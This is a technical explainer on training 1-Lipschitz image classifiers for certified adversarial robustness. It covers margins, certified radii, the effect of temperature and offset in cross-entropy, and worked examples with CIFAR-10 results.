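# Temperature, offset and certificate regularization in the training of 1-Lipschitz classifiers

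## How a 1-Lipschitz network certifies its predictions

A 1-Lipschitz classifier is a neural network whose output can never change by more than its input does. This property matters because ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person can't see the difference but the network labels them wrongly. Such a picture usually exists close to one that the network labels correctly, and simple search procedures find it. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), recounts how successive defences held up against the attacks of their day and then failed when someone searched harder. With a 1-Lipschitz network, a single evaluation on an input is enough to calculate a distance within which provably no perturbation changes the predicted label.

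1-Lipschitz networks provide this proof, but they tend to classify fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary networks do. How many fewer depends a good deal on the loss function minimized in training, which is usually cross-entropy. The temperature rescales the network's scores inside the loss. The offset lowers the correct class's score, so that the loss still penalizes a correct prediction with a narrow margin, and certificate regularization adds a term that rewards wide margins.

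### From margin to certified radius

For an input x, the network outputs a vector z of raw scores called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs, so the logit vectors of any x and x′ are at most L times as far apart as x and x′ are. All distances here are Euclidean. A 1-Lipschitz network has L ≤ 1 whatever its weights, while in an unconstrained network L can grow during training. The margin m is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and it is negative when the network misclassifies the input.

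Now take an input that the network classifies correctly as class c, and let an adversary add a perturbation of length ε. The logit vector moves by some vector Δ whose length is at most Lε. Before the perturbation, class c led any rival j by at least m. The lead changes by Δ_c − Δ_j, which is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √(1² + 1²) = √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead can shrink by at most √2 · Lε:

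new lead ≥ m − √2 · L · ε

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ε < m / (√2 · L), and this bound is the certified radius.

The √2 arises because the adversary can move two logits at once. A perturbation of length ε can move the logit vector by at most Lε. If all of that movement lowers the correct logit, the lead shrinks by Lε. The lead shrinks most, by √2 · Lε, when the movement is split evenly, so that the correct logit falls by Lε/√2 and the rival rises by the same amount. For example, if L = 1 and the top two logits are 1.2 and 0.7, the margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354. A perturbation of exactly that length could at worst bring both logits to 0.95, a tie.

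Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave an early statement of this certificate and a sharper variant for networks that end in a linear layer. Let w_c and w_j be the rows of the last weight matrix for the predicted class c and a rival j. If the layers before it are 1-Lipschitz, the lead of c over j divided by the length of w_c − w_j is a valid radius against that rival. The certificate is the smallest such radius over all rivals. When the rows are perpendicular and of length 1, their difference has length √2, which gives the ordinary formula. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, use the variant to drop the perpendicularity requirement, which becomes a burden when there are a hundred classes. Some theoretical work treats two-class problems with a single output whose sign is the prediction. The radius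 is then |f(x)| for a 1-Lipschitz f, without the √2, because only one output can change.

A large margin alone does not guarantee that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around one photograph. The margin of a ResNet-56, a standard unconstrained network, falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34 at the same photograph, but this gives it a certified radius of about 0.24. The certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within that radius, not that it is correct. For a misclassified input, the same calculation proves that the network predicts the same wrong class throughout the neighbourhood.

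### Clean, certified and attacked accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at ε is the share that it both classifies correctly and certifies with a radius of at least ε.

The usual values of ε for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1. The denominator is 255 because researchers rescale the 256 brightness levels of a digital image to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 36/255 could change one colour value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a level each. Even ε = 1 allows only about 4.6 levels per value when spread evenly. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, tested at 36/255, which allowed direct comparison with published results. Prach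 and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, added ε = 1, a harder test than earlier work on CIFAR-10 had reported. The usual values differ for other datasets, and Li and colleagues used 1.58 for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

The table gives the margin a 1-Lipschitz network needs to certify each radius, and the accuracy of the largest network that Prach and Lampert trained on CIFAR-10.

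| Radius ε | In decimals | Margin needed at L = 1 | Accuracy of the largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0 | above 0 | 71.6% |
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.200 | 64.0% |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 0.399 | 56.4% |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 0.599 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 23.7% |

The input with margin 0.5 from the example above is certified at radii 36/255 and 72/255 but not at 108/255. A certified figure for a network is therefore not very informative without the radius.

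The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are correctly classified and that no perturbation within ε can flip. Nobody can compute it for networks of useful size, but two measurable quantities bound it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because the certificate may be smaller than the actual distance to the nearest adversarial example. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports its results as upper bounds of this kind, most of them tighter than those from established attacks.

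One network tested by Li and colleagues had 72.16% clean accuracy, 58.26% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, and 64.12% accuracy under projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the gradient step by step towards a misclassification. Their table of attacks does not state the radius. If it was also 36/255, the network's true robust accuracy at that radius lies between the last two figures, which are about six points apart. Comparing one network's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under attack would be a mistake, because certified accuracy can only understate robustness and accuracy under attack can only overstate it.

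### Keeping the constant at 1

Any standard feed-forward network has a finite Lipschitz constant, so in principle the certificate applies to all of them. But computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, and the easily computed upper bound, the product of the layers' constants, is usually far too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their own bound, on a network trained without regularization, was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Overestimating the constant shrinks every certified radius by the same factor. Designers therefore fix the constant in the architecture.

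The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, the most by which it stretches any vector. Capping that value at 1 is enough for the proof, but *LipSSD* (2026) notes, for object detectors, that the smaller singular values can still weaken the gradients during backpropagation. Li and colleagues saw many singular values drift to 0 under such a cap, and instead built convolutions from orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. Prach and Lampert use a method that takes less computation, rescaling each column of an arbitrary matrix by a factor computed from its overlaps with the other columns. This guarantees a largest singular value of at most 1, and training alone then brings the matrix close to orthogonal. The common activation ReLU, which replaces negative values with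 zero, is also 1-Lipschitz but discards part of the gradient. Many of these networks instead use sorting activations such as MaxMin, which takes values in pairs and outputs the larger, then the smaller. This changes only the order of the values, so the gradient keeps its full length.

The guarantee is proved for real numbers, and a software implementation can invalidate it. One popular method of estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a published certifier in which the certifier certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but adversarial examples within that radius contradicted this figure.

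### The training loss and its notation

A network can satisfy every constraint above and still have margins close to zero. Its certificates would then be correct but cover only perturbations too small to matter. The constraints don't guarantee large margins, so these have to come from training.

Cross-entropy works on probabilities. The softmax function produces them by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the cross-entropy CE is then minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Prach and Lampert train with a more general form:

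ℓ(z, y) = t · CE( softmax( (z − u·y) / t ), y )

The label y is one-hot, a vector with 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so the term u·y subtracts the offset u from the correct logit and leaves the others alone. The temperature t is a positive number that divides all the logits. Written out for correct class c, with the sum running over all other classes j, the loss is

ℓ = t · log( 1 + Σ exp( (z_j − z_c + u) / t ) )

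The loss ℓ depends on the logits only through the leads z_c − z_j, each reduced by u and then divided by t. Setting t = 1 and u = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy, the default in the usual software. The factor t in front cancels the 1/t produced by differentiation, which keeps the gradients on the same scale for every t. The derivative of ℓ with respect to the logits is therefore p − y, where p is the softmax output.

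In a two-class example, a network classifies an input correctly with a margin of 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.354. The default loss assigns the correct class a probability of 62%. With the same network, t = 1/4 raises the probability to 88%. Prach and Lampert's main setting combines t = 1/4 with u = √2, the margin that a radius of 1 requires in an adaptation of Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method. This lowers the probability to 2.5%, so the loss penalizes the correctly classified input as if it were badly misclassified.

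Papers use the word "temperature" in opposite senses. Prach and Lampert divide the logits by it, while Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, multiply by it and write it τ. Brau and colleagues, who divide, say that a higher temperature helps certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy, whereas Béthune and colleagues associate a higher τ with a closer fit and higher accuracy. These statements agree, because a higher temperature in the first sense is a lower τ. Throughout, t divides the logits and the logit scale s = 1/t multiplies them, so τ is a value of s. Some authors also call the offset a margin, but here the offset u is a chosen parameter of the loss and the margin m is measured on the network.

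### Rescaling a trained network

Multiplying all the logits of a trained network by a constant a > 0 changes no prediction, because the largest logit stays the largest. The margin becomes a·m and the Lipschitz constant a·L, so the certified radius is a·m / (√2 · a·L) = m / (√2 · L), as before. A temperature applied after training can therefore change the probabilities that the network reports, but not its clean or certified accuracy.

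Béthune and colleagues also point out that any unconstrained network g with Lipschitz constant L has a 1-Lipschitz counterpart g/L with the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness to attack. Rescaling alone does not make an ordinary network certifiably robust, however. The ResNet-56 described earlier loses a margin of 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, so its constant must be at least 10.2 / (√2 · 0.07), or about 100. Dividing by it leaves a margin of at most 0.1 at that photograph, and the prediction is as easy to overturn as before. The scale does matter during training, because cross-entropy depends on the absolute size of the logits and a network with L fixed at 1 cannot enlarge them freely.

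## What cross-entropy does when the logits cannot grow

An unconstrained network and a 1-Lipschitz network can make the same predictions and still have very different cross-entropy losses, because only the unconstrained network can enlarge its logits freely. The effect is easiest to follow with two classes and a single output f(x). The labels y are +1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of f(x), and y·f(x) is positive exactly when the prediction is right. With logit scale s, the cross-entropy on one input is

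loss = log( 1 + exp( −s · y · f(x) ) )

This leaves out Prach and Lampert's factor t, which does not change which network minimizes the loss. The loss is positive for every finite score and approaches zero as y·f(x) grows.

### Why an unconstrained network has no best weights

Suppose an unconstrained network classifies every training input correctly. Doubling the weights and bias of its last layer doubles every score, which leaves the predictions unchanged but lowers the loss on every input. Doubling again lowers it further, so no finite weights minimize the loss. This argument fails if the network misclassifies even one training input, because the loss on that input rises as the scores are scaled up. But large networks without regularization can usually fit their whole training set.

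Béthune and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs on a line, at −1 and 1, whose labels are also −1 and 1. The model is f(x) = Wx + b. With b = 0, any positive W classifies both correctly. At s = 1, the loss is 0.313 for W = 1, 0.0067 for W = 5 and 0.000045 for W = 10, and it never reaches zero. Increasing W only rescales the scores, so the decision boundary stays at 0 and the certified radius stays at 1 for both points.

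Their general proof needs only two training inputs with different labels:

1. Take a sequence of networks whose average training loss tends to zero. No individual loss is negative, so the loss on each input must also tend to zero.
2. For an input x₁ labelled +1, this can happen only if f(x₁) tends to +∞. For an input x₂ labelled −1, f(x₂) must tend to −∞.
3. The difference f(x₁) − f(x₂) therefore grows without limit, while the distance between x₁ and x₂ stays fixed.
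4. The Lipschitz constant is at least the difference divided by the distance, so it tends to infinity.

The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants, so the weights of at least one layer must diverge too. The predicted probabilities on the training set all approach 0 or 1, however uncertain the task really is.

A small extension of the proof gives a bound that covers both kinds of network. Let the two inputs be a distance d apart. Their values of y·f(x) add up to f(x₁) − f(x₂), which is at most L·d, so on average they are at most L·d/2. Because the loss curve is convex, the average loss on the pair is at least the loss at the average score:

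average loss on the pair ≥ log( 1 + exp( −s · L · d / 2 ) )

The bound depends on the logit scale s and the Lipschitz constant L only through their product s·L. An unconstrained network can push the bound towards zero by raising L, whatever s is, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot raise L above 1, so for a given dataset only raising s can lower the bound.

To look for this growth in practice, Béthune and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and recorded the largest singular value of any weight matrix after each epoch. This value grew fivefold over 25 epochs. Validation accuracy was above 98% after the first epoch and then fluctuated between 98.5% and 99.5%, so nearly all of the growth came after the network had learned the task. The growth occurred with both optimizers they tried and in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. They tracked individual layers, not the Lipschitz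 constant of the whole network, so the experiment is more direct evidence that the weights diverge than that the constant does.

The growth is easy to overlook because it slows down. In the example on the line, the gradient with respect to W shrinks roughly as exp(−W). Starting from W = 0 with a step size of 1, gradient descent takes about 150 steps to reach W = 5 and about 22,000 to reach W = 10. Béthune and colleagues think most practitioners never noticed that the minimization has no solution because of these vanishing gradients and rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Regularization also hides the problem. Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) point out in *Temperature check* that the logits grow indefinitely when a model can fit its training data perfectly, but that a suitable penalty on how far the weights move guarantees an equilibrium in the linearized training they analyse.

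### Whether an unconstrained network undoes its temperature

If an unconstrained network can reach any scale, temperature should matter little. Multiplying the last layer by ten at s = 1/10 gives exactly the loss that the original network had at s = 1, so both settings allow the same losses and probabilities. Any lasting effect of s would have to come from the training path or from regularization that penalizes large weights. *Pay attention to your loss* treats ordinary networks as roughly the limit of a 1-Lipschitz network as s goes to infinity.

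Studies of ordinary networks confirm that the logits grow to compensate. *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) describes how backpropagation makes the logits counter the smoothing effect of a high temperature. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and saw the logits grow much faster at high temperature than at the default. Agarwala and colleagues varied s (their β) and the initial size of the logits independently. By the end of training, the scaled logits s·z on the training set were similar in size almost regardless of where they started.

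Agarwala and colleagues found that accuracy on new data depended strongly on s even though the final confidence did not, and they concluded that temperature acts through the dynamics of training. When s is small, the weights must move further before the scaled logits change much, so the network's internal features change more. The best s was about 0.01 for one residual network on CIFAR-10 and about 10 for the same kind of network with batch normalization, which standardizes activations within each batch. On the large image dataset ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 77.37% accuracy with s = 0.3, compared with 76.51% for the standard recipe.

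Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) report similar gains in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*. Their ResNet-50 reached 94.26% on CIFAR-10 at t = 1, 95.41% at t = 10 and 95.05% at t = 100. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 74.58% at t = 1 to 78.27% at t = 30. A transformer that they only fine-tuned stayed between 98.0% and 98.5% on CIFAR-10 across a thousandfold range of temperatures. Their loss has no factor t in front, so raising t also shrinks the gradient steps. They therefore repeated part of the comparison at a learning rate ten times lower, and the high temperature still did better.

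Masarczyk and colleagues found larger differences inside the network. At high temperature the logits grow mainly along a few directions, because the layers' strongest singular vectors line up with one another early in training. The logits of their ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 normally vary in 99 independent directions, but in only 72 when training starts with small scaled logits, which is equivalent to a high temperature. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet the number fell from 947 to 128. The last layers of the high-temperature networks were also less useful for classifying images from an unfamiliar dataset, even where accuracy on the original task was comparable. So an unconstrained network largely undoes the temperature's effect on the size of the scaled logits, but the path it takes during training can still change accuracy by a few points and lastingly affects the features.

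Training at t = 100 probably did not make the ResNet-50 of Xuan and colleagues more robust, even though its CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack was 94.29%, compared with 0% when trained at t = 1. The attack was an untargeted projected gradient attack that could change each colour value by up to 8/255, and it computed its gradients at t = 1. A network whose logits have grown to suit t = 100 is almost certain of its predictions at t = 1, so the gradient is tiny and gives the attack no clear direction. Xuan and colleagues report that the protection does not hold against targeted attacks, which steer towards one chosen wrong class. True robust accuracy is at most 94.29% and apparently much lower.

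### With the slope fixed, a minimum exists

Béthune and colleagues prove that, on a bounded set of inputs, some 1-Lipschitz function attains the lowest cross-entropy. Take a sequence of 1-Lipschitz functions whose loss approaches the lowest possible value, and let D be the greatest distance between any two inputs. Each function's score can vary by at most D across the inputs. If the score were far above D at one input, it would be large and positive everywhere, and the loss on every input labelled −1 would be huge. The same holds for very negative scores and the inputs labelled +1. The scores in the sequence must therefore stay within fixed bounds. Because the functions are bounded and all 1-Lipschitz, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem guarantees that some subsequence converges. Its limit is also 1-Lipschitz and attains the minimum.

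The first step fails in an unconstrained network because the scores can go to +∞ on one class and −∞ on the other at the same time. The theorem covers all 1-Lipschitz functions, but a network of a given size may only come close to the best one. No one has proved that the orthogonal networks used in practice can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, although Béthune and colleagues say they have not yet found one that these networks failed to approximate.

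The minimum loss is always above zero. If two training inputs with opposite labels are at distance 1, their scores can differ by at most 1, and the loss is lowest when the scores are +0.5 and −0.5. Both predictions are then right, and both certified radii are 0.5. No classifier could do better on both points, since the decision boundary has to cross the segment between them and the two radii can't add up to more than 1. Yet at s = 1 the loss is log(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.474, which is less than a third below the loss from guessing, log 2 = 0.693, given by a function that outputs 0 everywhere. Someone used to unconstrained networks would read such a loss as a failure to fit the data, which Béthune and colleagues suggest is one source of the belief that 1-Lipschitz networks lack expressive power.

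At s = 20 the same function has a loss of 0.000045. The best scores are ±0.5 at every s, so in this example the logit scale changes the reported loss but not the learned function. With more inputs, where improving the score at one can worsen the score at another, the scale also changes the learned function.

### How the gradient is shared among inputs

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is −s·y·σ(−s·y·f(x)), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) is the logistic function. The factor s in front is the same for all inputs. Prach and Lampert's factor t cancels it, and Béthune and colleagues compensate for it by halving the learning rate whenever they double s. The weight σ(−s·y·f(x)), which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class, differs between inputs. The table compares two inputs with scores of size 0.5, one that the network classifies correctly and one that it misclassifies.

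| Logit scale s | Lowest loss in the two-point example | Weight of the correct input | Weight of the misclassified input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 | 22,000 |

The ratio is exp(s·|f(x)|), so it gets closer to 1 as the scores get smaller. At a score of 0.141, which certifies the common test radius of 36/255, a correctly classified input at s = 1 has 87% of the weight of one misclassified by the same margin. With ten classes the difference is even smaller. If the correct logit leads all nine others by 0.5, the default loss assigns the correct class a probability of 15%, and the gradient on its logit has size 0.85. If one rival is ahead by 0.5 and the other eight are level with the correct class, the gradient has size 0.91.

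In an unconstrained network this near-equality is temporary. As the logits grow, s·L rises and the weight shifts to the inputs that the network still gets wrong. Xuan and colleagues derive the same pattern for ordinary networks, where a low temperature concentrates the updates on hard inputs and a high one treats all inputs much alike. A 1-Lipschitz network at s = 1 stays in the high-temperature case throughout training, unless its inputs are very far apart. The loss continues to favor larger scores on inputs that the network already classifies well, and these inputs compete with the hard ones for a limited slope.

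Béthune and colleagues prove that, at the minimum, the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to the score has a positive lower bound across all training inputs, so the gradient does not vanish as it can in unconstrained networks. They present this as an advantage, but the bound can be very small. In the two-point example at s = 20, the weight at the minimum is 0.000045. They also expect training to be noisy near the minimum, because gradients that are individually large cancel only on average.

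The effect on the learned function appears when easy inputs outnumber hard ones. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on two classes, each with 90% of its data in one cluster and 10% in another. The network fitted the smaller clusters at high s but treated them as noise at low s.

A smaller version can be worked out by hand. Put nine inputs labelled +1 at one place and a single input labelled −1 at a distance of 0.5. The best function uses its full slope between them, so if the nine inputs have score a, the single one has a − 0.5. The loss is lowest where the combined weight of the nine equals the weight of the one:

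9 · σ(−s · a) = σ( s · (a − 0.5) )

At s = 1 the solution is a ≈ 2.26, and the function misclassifies the single input, which has a score of 1.76. This happens for every s below 2·log 17, or about 5.7, even though a 1-Lipschitz function that classifies all ten inputs correctly exists. At s = 20 the solution is a ≈ 0.31, the single input has a score of −0.19, and all ten predictions are right, but the certified radius of the nine easy inputs has dropped from 2.26 to 0.31. Increasing s from 1 to 20 raises clean accuracy from 90% to 100% and lowers certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 90% to zero.

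## The temperature and the balance between accuracy and robustness

In the ten-input example above, a higher logit scale s raised clean accuracy and lowered certified accuracy. Researchers also use the temperature t = 1/s to trade one for the other on real images. But this trade-off holds only over part of the range of s. When s is too low, both accuracies fall, and the default s = 1 can already be too low.

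### Temperature acts as a Lipschitz constant

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network f is trained at temperature t with no offset. The loss depends on f only through f/t, which is a (1/t)-Lipschitz function. Conversely, every (1/t)-Lipschitz function g equals f/t for some 1-Lipschitz f, namely f = t·g. The two searches therefore have the same lowest loss:

min over 1-Lipschitz f of average CE( softmax(f/t) ) = min over (1/t)-Lipschitz g of average CE( softmax(g) )

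The best f and the best g differ only by the factor t, so they make the same predictions and have the same certified radii. Training a 1-Lipschitz network at t = 1/4 thus amounts to training a 4-Lipschitz network with ordinary cross-entropy.

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) applies this equivalence directly. It removes the temperature from the loss and gives the network a Lipschitz constant of L instead of 1. Its ResNet-18 has 18 constrained layers, each allowed a constant of L^(1/18), which is about 1.08 for L = 4 and 1.31 for L = 128. The equivalence only concerns which function minimizes the loss. Spreading L over the layers changes the gradients each layer receives, so two training runs at equivalent settings may end with different functions.

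Dividing the logits after training leaves every certificate unchanged, whereas training with a different temperature produces a different f. Prach and Lampert likewise report unsatisfactory results from dividing the weights of a finished network by their Lipschitz constants. If the constraint applies during training, the optimizer can look for weights that fit the data well within it.

### The scale of the input counts too

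Preprocessing can unintentionally change the effective Lipschitz constant. If a program multiplies all pixel values by k before passing them to the network, any two images become k times as far apart, so a 1-Lipschitz network is a k-Lipschitz function of the original image. Training then depends on the product s·L·k, and a radius certified on the rescaled image must be divided by k to apply to the original.

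The factor k is often large. A common CIFAR-10 recipe divides each colour channel by its standard deviation, which is about 0.25 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so k is about 4. Béthune and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 256 in one CIFAR-10 experiment and from 0 to 1 in another, so a logit scale of 1 in the first corresponds to 256 in the second. Chiron and colleagues do not state how they normalize their images. A value of s or L that works well in one paper can therefore be a poor choice in another, even for the same dataset and architecture.

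### Low logit scale: the Wasserstein objective

With two classes and a single output f(x), the cross-entropy for small s is

log( 1 + exp(−s·y·f) ) = log 2 − s·y·f/2 + s²·f²/8 − …

The constant log 2 does not depend on f, and for small s the second term outweighs all the later ones. Minimizing the loss then amounts to maximizing the average signed score y·f(x), which is the Wasserstein objective. When the two classes are equally common, the maximum of this objective over all 1-Lipschitz functions is half the Wasserstein-1 distance between the classes. That distance is the smallest average distance the inputs of one class would have to move for their distribution to match the other's.

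In the two-class case, |f(x)| is the certified radius, so the average signed score is the average certified radius, with misclassified inputs counted as negative. Béthune and colleagues call this the mean certifiable robustness. The Wasserstein solution maximizes it among 1-Lipschitz functions, so the low-s limit gives the most robust classifier in this sense.

It can still classify badly, because the objective never saturates. Raising a score from 10 to 10.1 counts as much as raising one from −0.05 to 0.05, although only the change across zero corrects a prediction. Béthune and colleagues construct a case in which almost half of the predictions are wrong:

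1. Put n inputs labelled −1 at positions 0, 4, 8 and so on along a line, and n inputs labelled +1 at positions 3, 7, 11 and so on.
2. The cheapest way to move the negative inputs onto the positive ones shifts each by 3 to the right. Every Wasserstein-optimal f must then rise by the full 3 within each such pair.
3. Between one pair and the next there is a gap of only 1, over which f can fall by at most 1. Its scores therefore rise by at least 2 from each pair to the next.
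4. The scores of both labels climb together, so no threshold can separate them. The best threshold lies inside one of the pairs. It gets that pair right, along with every negative input to the left and every positive input to the right, which makes n + 1 correct predictions out of 2n.

With 20 inputs of each label, the Wasserstein solution's accuracy is at most 52.5%, and its error approaches one half as n grows. Yet inputs with different labels are at least 1 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz function that alternates between −0.5 and +0.5 classifies them all correctly with a certified radius of 0.5. The average signed score of this function is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the Wasserstein solution.

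The construction allows any threshold because the Wasserstein objective doesn't fix one. If the classes are equally common, adding a constant to every score helps one class exactly as much as it hurts the other. Otherwise, the objective keeps improving as the constant shifts the scores further toward the more common class. Similarly, in the ten-input example, nine inputs outweighed the tenth at low s.

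With K classes, expanding the softmax in the same way at a low logit scale s gives a loss of about log K − s·(z_c − z̄), where z_c is the correct class's logit and z̄ is the average of all the logits. Minimizing this loss increases the correct class's lead over the average logit, but the certificate depends on its lead over the largest other logit. A network can increase the lead over the average by lowering the logits of classes that were already implausible, which does not increase the certified radius.

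### High logit scale: only errors count

For the opposite limit, it helps to keep the factor t in front of the loss. In the two-class case, where m stands for y·f(x), the loss is t·log(1 + exp(−m/t)). If m is positive, the exponential vanishes as t goes to 0, and the loss with it. If m is negative, the logarithm is close to −m/t, and the loss tends to −m. The limit is

max(0, −m)

If K is the number of classes and m is the usual margin, the loss lies between max(0, −m) and max(0, −m) + t·log K. For ten classes, t·log K is 2.30 at the default temperature t = 1, 0.58 at t = 1/4 and 0.12 at t = 1/20. As t approaches 0, the loss on a correct prediction therefore approaches 0, however small its margin.

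The limit penalizes each error in proportion to how negative its margin is, so one input with a margin of −1 adds as much to the loss as ten inputs with margins of −0.1. This weighting makes no difference if some 1-Lipschitz function classifies the whole training set correctly, since that function has a loss of zero. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a function exists whenever the classes are separated by some minimum distance.

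Many functions may then have a limiting loss of zero, including one that outputs 0 everywhere. At any finite s, these functions can still differ in the remainder of the loss. If a function classifies every training input correctly, this remainder is roughly proportional to the sum of exp(−s·m) over the training set, where m is the margin of each input. The smallest margin dominates this sum when s is large, so the best function maximizes the smallest margin.

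A classifier can favor accuracy without giving up all robustness. According to Béthune and colleagues, the signed distance function has the largest certificates among the most accurate classifiers. Its value is the distance to the decision boundary, with a sign that indicates the class. Brau and colleagues explain that the score of a 1-Lipschitz two-class network can never exceed that distance, and is smaller wherever the network's slope is below 1. For a signed distance function, the certificate is exactly the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

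Béthune and colleagues also describe the loss between the two limits. Its gradient has the same form as that of a Wasserstein objective that weights each input by its gradient weight from the previous section. At very low s the weights are nearly equal, which gives the ordinary Wasserstein objective. The weights change as the network learns, so the objective changes too.

### Three points on a line

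An example with three inputs shows both limits and the change from one to the other:

| Position x | Label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | + | 10% |
| 0 | − | 50% |
| 4 | + | 40% |

Call the score at the middle input b. The other two inputs are positive, so their scores should be as high as the slope limit allows, which is b + 1 at x = −1 and b + 4 at x = 4. Only b remains to be chosen. Raising it helps the two positive inputs and hurts the negative one, and the loss is lowest where these effects balance:

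0.5 · σ(s·b) = 0.1 · σ(−s·(b + 1)) + 0.4 · σ(−s·(b + 4))

σ is the logistic function, and the certified radius is again the absolute score. At s = 1 the solution is b ≈ −1.49, where the left side is 0.5 · 0.184 = 0.092 and the right side is 0.1 · 0.620 + 0.4 · 0.075 = 0.092. Solving the equation for other values of s gives the following results.

| Logit scale s | Score at −1 | Score at 0 | Score at 4 | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 0.25 |
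|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit s → 0 | −0.70 | −1.70 | 2.30 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | −0.49 | −1.49 | 2.51 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | −0.06 | −1.06 | 2.94 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 3.27 | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.46 | −0.54 | 3.46 | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Limit s → ∞ | 0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 | 100% | 40% | 100% |

At low s, the function misclassifies the small group at x = −1 and gives the large group next to it a wide radius. At high s, it divides the available slope equally between the two groups. The function classifies the input at x = −1 correctly once b rises above −1. Setting b = −1 in the balance equation gives σ(−s) = 0.1 + 0.8·σ(−3s), whose solution is s ≈ 2.18.

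Certified accuracy at radius 1 falls from 90% to 40% at the same value of s. This is unavoidable because the inputs at −1 and 0 are only 1 apart, so no classifier can certify the input at 0 at that radius and also classify the input at −1 correctly. At radius 0.25 there is no such conflict, and raising s from 1 to 4 improves both clean and certified accuracy. Whether a higher s reduces robustness therefore depends on the radius used to measure it.

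The average signed score is the same in every row, since 0.1·(b + 1) − 0.5·b + 0.4·(b + 4) = 1.7 for any b. All of these functions are therefore optimal for the Wasserstein objective, including both the classifier with 90% accuracy and the one with 100%. The limit s → 0 still selects a single function because the next term of the expansion, s²·f²/8, penalizes large scores and so favors scores centred on zero. In larger problems the logit scale usually changes the shape of the function as well as its threshold.

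### The front on CIFAR-10

Béthune and colleagues tested how far the loss alone can move a network between accuracy and robustness. They trained a small convolutional network with 0.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10 many times, for 300 epochs each. They kept the architecture and data augmentation fixed and varied only the loss and its parameters, adjusting the learning rate to match. They tried cross-entropy with different logit scales and two losses built on an explicit margin.

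Béthune and colleagues plotted each finished network by its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255. For all three losses, the networks fell along an accuracy-robustness front, the set of trained models for which neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. Changing the loss parameter moved the network along this front, with clean accuracy reaching as high as 88.2%. They report every run but give no error bars. They conclude that a single training run per method can't show which of two architectures is better, and that researchers should compare whole fronts instead.

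Exact figures are available for a related experiment, which used a larger network with 1.6 million parameters, no data augmentation and pixel values from 0 to 1, so its logit scales don't correspond to those of the front described above. The table shows the networks trained on all of the CIFAR-10 training data, and its last column gives their accuracy under projected gradient descent at radius 36/255.

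| Logit scale s | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Attacked at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 39.5% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | **30.4%** | 43.4% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | **36.2%** | 29.3% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 56.8% | **44.6%** | 33.0% | 23.1% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% | **56.8%** |
| 8 | **62.8%** | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% |

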